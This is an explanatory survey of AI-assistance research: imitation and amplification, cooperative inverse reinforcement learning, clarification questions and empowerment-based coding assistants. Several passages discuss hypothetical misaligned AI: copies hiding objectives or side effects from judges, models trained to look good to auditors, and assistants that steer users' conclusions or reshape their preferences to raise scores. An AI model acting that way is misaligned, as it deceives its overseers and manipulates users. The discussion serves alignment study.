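The author also suspects, but calls it a wild guess, that reinforcement would take longer to corrupt a model that starts from a well-defined prediction, because a user would never scheme against themselves. The silent-teacher experiment by Cohen and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, since reinforcement there also started from an imitator.

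### Small errors in many copies

In a discussion under Evan Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), alignment researcher John Wentworth argued roughly that an AI that imitates people should be at least as safe as those people, provided that it does the kind of work they would have done and imitates them correctly. Amplification makes both conditions harder to meet, because people don't normally solve problems by passing notes between thousands of copies of themselves that each exist for an hour, and the copies will contain errors.

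Yudkowsky thinks the errors would be fatal. Another participant, Edouard Harris, had described a trusted man, Bob, whose mind runs on a computer at a million times normal speed, giving him a million years to think before anyone built a more dangerous AI. Yudkowsky replied that nobody would have a faithful copy of Bob in time. "The imitated Bobs are imperfect", he wrote, and if people scaled them up to do vast amounts of work, they would kill everyone. He added that even a perfect copy of Bob would break if people did complicated enough things with him, but he expected the scheme to fail long before that. Hubinger agreed that plain imitation wouldn't be safe to amplify, because a model that behaves like Bob may have a different objective that happens to produce the same behaviour. He planned instead to find a kind of model whose actual objective is to imitate an amplified Bob and which has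 no goals beyond its next action.

The kind of errors the copies make matters a lot. In an earlier written exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he would worry much less about a copy that was exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligent. He was worried about a copy that merely seemed human to a human judge, because it could differ from a person in any way the judge couldn't detect. Suppose you train a system to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. You can easily check that a program solves the cube, but you might never notice if it also used the computer's memory to send out phone signals.

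Yudkowsky also argued that a system made up of good people isn't necessarily good. If each person carries out one step of a calculation that none of them understands, their good intentions can't affect the result. Zhu gives a more everyday example, in which someone wants to increase YouTube's revenue and one group of agents decides to do it by increasing views. A second group, which doesn't know what the views are for, counts every view three times.

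Christiano agreed with much of this. He said perfect imitation wasn't plausible and his plan didn't rely on it. The copies could make many mistakes, perhaps too many to be competent, as long as they never worked towards harmful ends of their own. He also wants them to help people find and correct mistakes, and calls such assistants corrigible. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he argues that an assistant with only a rough idea of what you want can still tell that you don't want it to lie to you, that you want it to turn off when you press the off button, and that you want it to get better at understanding what you want. He compares successive systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep gets corrected, rather than on a balance beam.

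The disagreement is about how much of the error inherited from earlier rounds the assistants and their overseers can remove. If each round adds one unit of error and they remove none, there are 100 units after 100 rounds. If they remove 20% of the inherited error each round, the total levels off at 5 units. Christiano expects the fraction removed to stay well above zero. But each round also has to copy the ability to notice and correct errors, so that ability may decline as errors build up. Christiano accepts that a learned habit of being correctable can fail in unusual situations and isn't enough protection by itself. According to Zhu, Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the whole approach if machines couldn't safely learn such a habit or if it didn't last.

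Christiano's answer to the problem of 100 rounds also relies less on copying. Zhu writes that imitation mostly gets each new model started, and that most of the safety is supposed to come from reinforcement. The person and many copies of the previous model occasionally audit the new model in depth. They ask it why it acted as it did, and penalise it heavily if any of its reasons seem subversive. The new model should be weaker than the team auditing it, because training loses some of the ability that amplification gained. But this plan needs a way to find out what a neural network is really thinking, which Zhu lists as an open problem.

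The case for plain copying was that a copy does only what the person would do. The more the scheme relies on audits, the less that argument supports it, because training a model for approval rewards it for looking good to its auditors. Christiano's reply makes it plausible that small copying errors needn't be fatal, but it adds a second training objective that has to be justified separately.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argues in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) that systems built by iterated amplification would be too weak to matter much. But he still likes the idea of an AI that judges each plan by what its supervisor would think of it now. The supervisor would now reject a plan to trick them into being pleased, even if the trick might earn their approval later. Byrnes thinks people already work somewhat like this, as when someone who takes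 pride in being honest refuses to deceive a person they admire, even if they are sure they could get away with it.

Byrnes describes two obstacles, which he takes from Abram Demski. First, no person could review billions of plans, so the AI would need a learned stand-in for the supervisor, and the stand-in might be wrong. Second, the stand-in would be no use for judging a plan that relied on physics the supervisor had never heard of. Christiano's research was meant to deal with both, but Byrnes doesn't believe it does. He says he has no plan of his own yet.

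### Whether a simulated year still expresses the user's wishes

Suppose the copying works, and a user has a question that deserves a year of thought, or about 2,000 working hours. Four levels of delegation give 781 hours, and five give 3,906, which is more than enough. About four-fifths of those 3,906 hours would go to copies at the bottom of the tree, each of whom sees one small question and may not know what it is for.

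If you spent a year on a novel, you would learn things, your taste would change, and you might end up wanting to write a different book. No copy in the tree lives through such a year. Each starts out as you are today and passes on only what fits into an answer. This keeps the result closer to your present self, but it also leaves out much of what makes a year of thought valuable. Zhu describes a version in which the copies share a written memory, so that people who start without calculus could eventually design a rocket. The copies can then learn, but their views can also move away from yours.

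Zhu says you should expect an amplified assistant to reason in ways you approve of, but not to reason like you or reach the conclusions you would have reached. That is enough for estimating the cost of a tunnel, but it is less reassuring for decisions that depend on taste, especially a taste that is hard to put into words. Zhu notes that people struggle to split up tasks they do without explicit knowledge, such as translating a sentence. The same problem could arise with the ten lunches if the person really does like variety. The case for salad splits easily into questions about health and cost, while the pleasure of an occasional pastry doesn't, so using the tree might lead the person to choose ten salads.

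You could also approve of every step and still not approve of where the steps lead. Zhu accepts that an assistant that isn't trying to manipulate you could lead you to almost any conclusion, even to joining a terrorist group, through reasoning that seemed fine to you at every step. Zhu calls this a potentially severe problem but not a dealbreaker, since a brilliant human adviser could do the same and Christiano isn't trying to prevent it. But a human adviser would probably need months, which would give your friends time to notice.

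Christiano limits the problem by applying the reflection to short-term preferences. He asks what you would want the assistant to do next if you had thought about it for a long time, not what you would want from life. You can then look at each action and refuse it. This works well for a restaurant booking, but much less well for the transit system, where the reason for amplification was that one person can't judge the answer.

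Christiano has a similar worry about society. He told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that if a world with AI and a world without it came to different views about what is good, he wouldn't know which to trust. People whose views had changed for the worse would be happy with the result, and no outsider would be there to tell them to try again. A single user can at least compare the answer from the simulated year with what they want today, although they may have asked for the year because they didn't trust their current judgement.

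## Working out the person's goal and acting on it

Both kinds of copying aim to reproduce a person's behaviour. A third approach aims to achieve the person's goal, and uses behaviour only as evidence of what that goal is. Its standard formulation comes from a Berkeley group that included Stuart Russell. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes that a robot should always try to maximise the person's reward, while starting out uncertain what that reward is.

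Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes a person's actions and infers which reward function would make those actions optimal. Suppose a robot sees its owner head for the coffee machine every morning. It can infer that coffee has a high reward. But if it adopts the inferred reward function as its own, it will try to drink coffee itself instead of fetching some for its owner. The researchers avoid this by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximizing its owner's reward. Its observations change only its estimate of that reward.

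The other flaw they saw, which is harder to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the owner acts as efficiently as if nobody were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it, because it doesn't show where the spare coffee is or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate. An owner who wants help will explain these things, and a helpful robot will ask questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does.

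### The assistance game

To allow for teaching and asking, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the situation as a game between a person H and a robot R:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of world states.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the person and to the robot.
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when they take those actions.
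- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward when the true parameter is $\theta$.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is the probability of each starting state and parameter.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Chance draws the starting state and $\theta$. Both players know $P_0$, but only the person sees $\theta$. At each step both see the state, choose their actions, and see what the other did. They then receive the same reward, and the best pair of policies maximises

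$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

In the lunch example, $\theta$ would represent whether the person wants salad every day or variety. Because the person and the robot share the same reward, both benefit when the person teaches and the robot learns, so designers don't have to reward teaching or learning separately.

Now fix how the person behaves, as a policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$. To the robot, the person becomes one more part of the world that responds to events in a known way, and the only hidden fact is $\theta$. This makes the robot's side a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of planning when you can't see everything that matters. The robot keeps a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates it after each action it sees:

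$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

A good plan in a POMDP accounts for what each action might reveal as well as what it achieves, so the robot's plan can include asking questions without a separate rule for asking. Rohin Shah and colleagues developed this view in 2020. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) credit them with showing that such an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than conventional methods of learning a reward.

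Planning of this kind takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can discard the history of the game and keep only the current state and its probabilities for $\theta$, which makes the problem much easier than cooperation between two players who each have private information. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that the person has no uncertainty to reduce the computation by a further exponential factor, and dropped the assumption that the person acts rationally. *AssistanceZero* (2025) addresses a game with about $10^{400}$ possible rewards.

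### Why acting well alone is a poor way to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that a person who does what would be best if they were alone may not teach the robot as well as they could. In their example, the person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1 - \theta$, and the robot initially treats every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

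Let $\theta = 0.49$, so the person slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples. A robot that treats this as an expert demonstration learns only that $\theta$ is somewhere below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, a strong preference for staples, so it makes 90 of them.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
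| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's. When both players play optimally, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

The same thing happened in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, where a program played the person. The expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstration designed to teach also visited other good areas, and the robot then did significantly better from new starting points.

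Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to include detours in their demonstrations. A model trained to copy these demonstrations would reproduce the detours too.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an assistant has narrowed things down to two possible goals. Serving the right one is worth 10 and serving the wrong one is worth −10. A question costs 1, for the person's time and attention, and always gets a true answer. Let $p$ be the assistant's confidence in the likelier goal. If it acts at once, it expects

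$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

If it asks first, it is sure to serve the right goal and gets $10 - 1 = 9$. Asking is better when $9 > 20p - 10$, or $p < 0.95$.

| Confidence in the likelier goal | Act now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 9 |
| 80% | 6 | 9 |
| 95% | 9 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9 |

More generally, let $L$ be how much worse it is to serve the wrong goal than the right one, and $c$ the loss from asking the question. The assistant should ask when $(1-p)L > c$. Here $L$ is 20. If mistakes were easy to undo and $L$ were only 2, asking would never be better than guessing. If $L$ were 2,000, as it might be for a large bank transfer, the assistant should ask unless it was at least 99.95% sure. Asking is less useful when the answers are unreliable. If the person answers wrongly one time in ten, the 95% threshold falls to 85%.

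The imitation objective has no term for uncertainty about the person's goal or for the burden of asking a question. Suppose the person wants salad on 60% of days and pastry on the rest, and nothing observable shows which they want today. A right order scores 10, a wrong one scores −10, and asking first subtracts 1. A copy that orders each food at the person's rates is right 52% of the time and averages 0.4. An assistant that always orders salad averages 2, and one that asks averages 9.

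A system trained to copy people will ask questions only in the situations where those people asked them. A waiter who has served the same customer for years may never need to ask what they want, so he is a poor model for a new system that doesn't know the customer. The cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues proposed asks for help only when it is unsure what the person would do, so uncertainty about what the person wants doesn't by itself lead it to ask.

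### Teaching language models when to ask

Researchers have known for years that a single well-chosen question can improve a system's answer, yet *Let Me Clarify* (2026) finds that such questions "remain scarce in practice". *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common method, asking whatever would most reduce uncertainty about the user, can lead to questions that don't help the assistant decide what to do. In its example, the assistant must choose between two flights on the same airline that land at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about them but wouldn't help the assistant choose, whereas asking when they need to arrive would.

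Huang and colleagues measure the value of a question by running a task several times from the same point, with and without the question, and comparing the results. They repeat the measurements during training because asking becomes more valuable as the assistant gets better at using answers, and less valuable as it gets better at working without them. Their method had the highest average score in all ten test settings, and beat the strongest competing method by 13.2 percentage points on travel tasks.

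*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game. Its method, REVOIR, needs no training. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weighs how well each fits the conversation so far. It then predicts how a user with each intention would answer a question, and estimates how much the answer would improve its action. It asks the question only if that improvement outweighs the burden of the exchange.

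The tests of REVOIR used simulated cooking tasks, in which a user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it had never seen and 59% of those of users in the examples. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. Each question lowered the score by only 0.0005, where a perfect result scored 1, so the penalty can't explain much of why REVOIR asked fewer questions. It presumably skipped questions because it predicted that the answers wouldn't change the meal.

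In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues sometimes let users correct a wrong answer. This makes $L$ smaller, so an assistant should ask less. With a small language model, REVOIR did ask less, and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. Ordinary reasoning models made no such adjustment, and generally asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned.

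In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an assistant an explicit penalty for each question it asks and each word of its answer, and training rewards it for accuracy minus those penalties. If a user asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, the assistant can guess whether they mean the men's or women's team, ask which one they mean, or give both numbers. The trained assistant adjusted to the penalties it was given, including values it had not met in training, while models that only had the penalties in their instructions did not, even when they reasoned step by step. Somebody still has to set the penalties, and Berant and colleagues leave inferring them from users' feedback to later work.

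Language models played the users in both of these studies. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) also trained with simulated users but then brought in real ones. They took very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. A simulated user who had the full description answered only what the assistant asked. The reward, which they call recovered utility, was the share of hidden details that appeared in the assistant's final description.

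When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask anything, the share was about 14% with or without training, so the assistant had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better. Assistants that could choose when to stop asking usually asked too few questions, and their share was 7 to 13 points lower.

In the human study, 76 people each tried to get an image generator to reproduce a series of photographs, for a total of 456 rounds. They answered an average of 2.81 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one, and their images ended up closer to the photographs with the trained assistant. Rounds also took less time, about 440 seconds instead of 534, although the conversations contained more words because both questions and answers were longer. But the assistant kept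 asking until the person told it to stop, so the study tested its choice of questions and not its ability to decide when to stop. Participants could also look at the photograph the whole time, so they always knew what they wanted, as an assistance game assumes everyone does.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

The best policies in the 2016 paper assume that the two players have agreed on everything beforehand. A real person and assistant have to learn to read each other. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, including Russell, gave the first efficient algorithms that provably do this. In each round of their game, the person sees their current preference and acts. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and then both see the reward.

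A pair of policies specifies what the person does for each preference and how the assistant responds to each action. With ten possible preferences and five actions each, there are $5^{10} \times 5^5$ pairs, or about 30 billion, so the players can't try them all. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' method guarantees that, in the long run, the players earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best pair would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in the class NP, which few computer scientists believe.

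How quickly the players approach the 63% mark depends on what they share at the start. Over $T$ rounds, their total shortfall from that mark grows at most roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If they start with a shared code linking sequences of the person's actions to policies for the assistant, the total grows as $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds.

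The 63% limit concerns the hardest games, and a task like ordering lunch may be far easier. But the guarantee requires the person, like the assistant, to follow an algorithm, and it requires the assistant to see an accurate score after every round. People rarely follow an algorithm, and a user's rating is only a rough version of that score.

### If there is no fixed reward to find

All of this assumes that the person has a reward function. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) questions whether a consistent one exists. Take someone who chooses fish over pasta, pasta over curry, and curry over fish. No set of scores for the three dishes fits those choices. An assistant that allows for mistakes in the person's choices will still find the best-fitting scores, and will then act on a preference the person doesn't have.

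People may also have preferences they haven't discovered yet. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) keeps the fixed reward but drops the assumption that the person knows it. The person tries several options and learns from experience how good each one is, while a robot helps them choose. A co-author's review, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, explains that the robot's task is hard only because the person is still learning. If the person already knew the best option and nearly always suggested it, the robot could choose whatever they suggested most often.

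This gives a third explanation for the ten lunches, which is that the person was new to the café and trying things out. If so, their last few orders would be better evidence of what they like than the first few. An assistant that settled on salad after six orders might stop them from finding the dish they like best.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues go further and let the person's preference change every round. But their guarantee holds only if the sequence of preferences is fixed before the game starts. They prove that what an assistant can learn is fundamentally limited if preferences may depend on earlier rounds. This matters because an assistant that chooses someone's news or meals for years will probably change their tastes. If the assistant is scored on whatever the person wants at the time, it could raise its score by making them easier to please.

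For short tasks, these replies seem good enough. A traveller's deadline doesn't change while an assistant books the flight, and the 2026 experiments tested tasks like this. For an assistant that stays with someone for years, treating $\theta$ as fixed leaves out much of the problem.

### Confident help towards the wrong goal

The assistant also needs a model of how people act on their goals, and a wrong model can make it confident about the wrong goal. Suppose it starts undecided between the two original readings of the ten lunches. It assumes that people who want variety order salad 60% of the time, and that people who want salad every day lapse 10% of the time. After six salads and four pastries, it is almost 96% sure that this person wants variety. With the stakes above, the assistant is just confident enough to act without asking.

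If the person actually wants salad every day and lapses 40% of the time, the assistant has reached the wrong answer and skipped the question that would have corrected it. If it had assumed the right lapse rate, it would have stayed at 50% and asked. It can't work out that rate from the orders alone because, as Shah agreed on AXRP, separating goals from mistakes in behaviour requires further assumptions.

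In the navigation task, the robot learned most when it expected a moderate amount of error from people, and less when it expected perfect or random behaviour. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR still worked well with an inaccurate model of the user, but they have not yet tested it with real people.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a case in which the person can't correct the robot whatever they do. A person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks, and only the person knows which. Partway through, one shape needs a block at the side next. The other is an L, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants the first shape and places a block at the side. The robot assumes that people act as if they were alone, so it expects this move every time from someone building the first shape and half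 the time from someone building the L. If it gave the first shape a probability of $b$ beforehand, it now gives it

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is below one half whenever $b$ is below one third, so a robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the L will finish the L. Placing the block on top instead would only make the robot more sure of the L.

To fix this, Lazarski and Fisac have the robot treat the move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the L could have made that clear by placing the block on top, so a block at the side must mean the other shape. The person can then get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough in games where each goal can have its own distinguishing action, and they confirm this in simulations of the block-building task.

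The remedy works less well if the person doesn't know that the robot is interpreting their moves this way. Suppose 90% of people want the L and place their next block at the side or on top equally often, as they would if building alone. A robot that treats every side block as a signal will build the right shape for only 55% of people, while one that always builds the L will be right for 90%. Lazarski and Fisac answer that the signalling robot still gives people more control over the outcome, but people can use that control only if they know how the robot interprets their moves.

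## Widening what the person can do without guessing the goal

An assistant that tries to infer someone's goal can get it wrong and act on the mistake with confidence. Some researchers would therefore have the assistant widen the range of things a person can bring about instead of inferring the goal, so that whatever the person turns out to want is easier to get. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or it could move the objects and let the person walk. Moving the objects doesn't require knowing where the person is going.

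### Counting doors in bits

The usual measure of what a person can bring about is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about what happens later:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s), \qquad I(A; S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $A$ is the person's action or sequence of actions, and $S'$ is the later state. $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. The formula measures how much of the uncertainty about the later state is settled by the person's action. It takes the uncertainty before the action is known and subtracts the uncertainty that remains afterward.

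Suppose someone stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. If they pick each door equally often, there are $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of uncertainty about where they will end up. Knowing their choice removes all of that uncertainty, so their empowerment is 2 bits. With eight doors it is 3 bits, and each further doubling of the number of doors adds one bit.

In an example from Du and colleagues, a robot controls four doors and a person wants to reach room C. A robot that tries to infer the goal gets it wrong and opens door B. A robot that measures the person's empowerment opens B and C, because a door adds to empowerment only if the person can get through it and it leads somewhere new. It doesn't open door A, which is too small for the person, or door D, which leads to the same place as C.

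Empowerment also depends on reliability. If a lift with four buttons takes you to the floor you chose 70% of the time and to each of the other three floors 10% of the time, your empowerment is 0.64 bits. A lift with two buttons that always worked would give you 1 bit.

Now suppose a perfect copy of the person predicts that they would take the third door and goes through it for them. The outcome is what the person would have chosen, but nothing they do now can change it, so their empowerment is 0 bits. This is an example of substitution. If an assistant had instead unlocked the doors and stepped aside, the person would have had 2 bits of empowerment and ended up in the same room. A score based only on the outcome would be the same in both cases.

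The person's influence comes out as zero because we measure it by what would happen if they acted differently. Suppose that every day, after the copy has chosen, the person points to the door they want. The copy is perfect, so the pointing matches the outcome every time. A program that looked only for correlations in the log would measure up to 2 bits of influence that the person doesn't have.

### A trapped person and a falling spacecraft

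Du and colleagues first tested the idea in a small grid world. Heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person who was trying to reach a goal square, and an assistant that couldn't see the goal could move the blocks. The assistant estimated the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. Du and colleagues compared it with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's moves. These are the results of 100 trials with blocks on all four sides of the person:

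| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither of them right | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, so the assistant had nothing more to learn from and the trial timed out. The empowerment assistant never got stuck like this, but it was slower. Du and colleagues conclude that inferring the goal is better when the list of possible goals is short and correct.

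They also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing site with three thrusters, with a copilot program that could override the player's controls. Computing true empowerment would have been too slow for a live game, so the copilot got a bonus based on how widely the lander's final positions varied over ten random simulated flights. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one that had no bonus. Both copilots earned reward for landing at the right site, although neither could see where it was. The study therefore tested empowerment as an addition to a goal and doesn't show that it can replace one.

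The bonus led the copilot to slow the lander down and steady it. Players' comments suggest that this gave them somewhat less sideways control, which most of them could work around. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions asked.

When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Hovering helps maximise the measure because a hovering lander can still go in more directions than a landed one.

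### Influence that people actually use

The 2005 definition counts everything a person could do, including things they would never think of doing. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces it with effective empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions affect the future given how the person and the assistant really behave:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

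Here $a^H_t$ is the person's action at time $t$, $s^+$ is the state at some random later time, and $\gamma$ sets how far into the future the measure extends. The formula no longer includes a maximum, so an assistant can estimate the quantity from experience working with the person. This let the researchers move from grid worlds to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

They also proved that high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum level of average reward if the measure looks far enough ahead and three assumptions hold: people choose better actions more often than worse ones, they can eventually reach every state, and the things they might want are spread evenly over all the states. But the average covers everything people might want, so the theorem guarantees little for one person with an unusual goal. The second assumption also fails in real life, where many states are out of reach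 whatever a person does.

Because effective empowerment measures actual behaviour, it can fall when someone starts getting what they want. In the ten lunches example, someone who orders salad 60% of the time and pastry 40% of the time has 0.97 bits of effective empowerment over each lunch. Suppose they really want salad every day, and one month they stop ordering pastry. Their order becomes perfectly predictable, so their effective empowerment falls to 0. Under the 2005 definition, their empowerment stays at 1 bit because they could still order the pastry.

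### Imitation that stops at the hard part

Ellis and colleagues used effective empowerment to train their coding assistant, a method they call Empower. The assistant stops writing where the code becomes hard to predict. When the next few words of a program are easy to guess, typing them gives the programmer little influence, so the assistant may as well write them.

The method needs only finished documents. It doesn't need ratings, or records of which suggestions people accepted. It has four steps:

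1. Pick a random point in a document and treat everything before it as what the person has written so far.
2. Have a language model work out how probable the real continuation was, token by token.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose combined probability is above a cutoff.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

In symbols, the number of tokens to keep is

$$i^* = \max \big\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\big\}$$

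where $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text so far, $\hat{\pi}$ is the language model that scores the continuation, and $\eta$ is a threshold in bits. The cutoff on the combined probability is $2^{-\eta}$.

Say a programmer has typed `for i in range(` and the finished program continues with four more tokens. The probabilities here are invented.

| Next token | Probability | Combined probability | Bits so far |
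|---|---|---|---|
| `n` | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| `)` | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| `:` | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| `total` | 0.10 | 0.09 | 3.47 |

With $\eta = 0.32$, the cutoff is 0.80. The assistant learns to write the first three tokens and stop, which leaves the programmer to decide what the loop does. With $\eta = 4$, the cutoff is 0.0625, and the assistant learns to write `total` as well.

Ellis and colleagues used a threshold of 0.32 in their simulations and 4 in their study with people. If every token had a probability of 0.97, the lower threshold would allow 7 tokens and the higher one 91.

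Empower is still imitation, and empowerment serves only as a stopping rule. The justification for the rule is an inequality. A person's next token can't carry more information about the later text than there is uncertainty about the token itself:

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1}; \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) \;\le\; H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

So a predictable token has little influence on average, but an unpredictable one doesn't necessarily have a lot. A variable's name may be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does, yet the assistant will learn to stop there too. Averages can also hide choices that matter. If 95% of programmers would write `<=` at a given point, the assistant will also write it for the 5% who needed `<`. The scoring model has no access to the problem the programmer is trying to solve, so it can't identify who those 5% are.

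### Simulated programmers

The assistants trained on solutions to 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. A language model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote these solutions, although Ellis and colleagues describe the method as learning from text that people wrote. The same model then played the programmer on 554 new problems. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected a suggestion and added up to ten tokens of its own.

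The simulations compared Empower with ordinary imitators, which trained on the same solutions but learned to write a fixed number of tokens each time. The comparison isolates the effect of the stopping rule. The table shows the share of problems that the simulated programmer solved with each assistant.

| Model used as the assistant | Empower | Imitates the next 20 tokens | Imitates the next 10 tokens | No training |
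|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 8.6% |

Training the assistant to imitate a fixed length of text was hardly better than not training it, so the choice of where to stop seems to account for nearly all of the gain. Empower's lead was less consistent when a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote the solutions and simulated the programmer. With Qwen3-8B as the assistant, the simulated programmer solved 21.8% of the problems using Empower and 19.8% using an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens, a difference within the margin of error.

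In October 2025, Ellis and colleagues reported an average improvement of 192% over a trained imitator. Their detailed results from that year show improvements of 31% to 191% over the 20-token imitator, depending on which models play the assistant and the programmer. The abstract of the 2026 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, omits the 192% figure and the statement that the assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, but keeps the main results of the study with people.

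### Eighteen real programmers

In the study with people, 18 participants each worked on one of two Python problems. One problem was to track a player who walks around a grid with lava squares. Participants spent 25 minutes on their problem alone, then 15 minutes on it with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

| | Empower | Untrained model, at most 20 tokens |
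|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the 18 participants, 14 preferred the assistant. Ellis and colleagues give a *p*-value of 0.015 for this preference, which matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.03. The difference in acceptance was clearer (*p* = 0.0002), but there is no clear evidence that participants found the assistant's suggestions more relevant (*p* = 0.240).

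People accepted fewer than one in ten suggestions from either assistant. Multiplying the acceptance rates by the number of suggestions gives about 17 accepted per person with Empower and about 21 with the untrained model. Empower's advantage apparently came from interrupting people less and leaving them less to clean up.

Because the study didn't include a trained imitator, its results can't show whether people liked the stopping rule itself or would have liked any assistant that made shorter and rarer suggestions. The simulations did test the stopping rule, but with a language model as the programmer. The study measured what people liked, accepted and deleted, but not how many of them solved the problem. Participants had already worked on the problem for up to 25 minutes before using either assistant, so they probably had a good idea of what they wanted to write. Ellis and colleagues add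 that everyday code differs from contest problems and may need a better way of estimating what is predictable.

### People the assistant isn't helping

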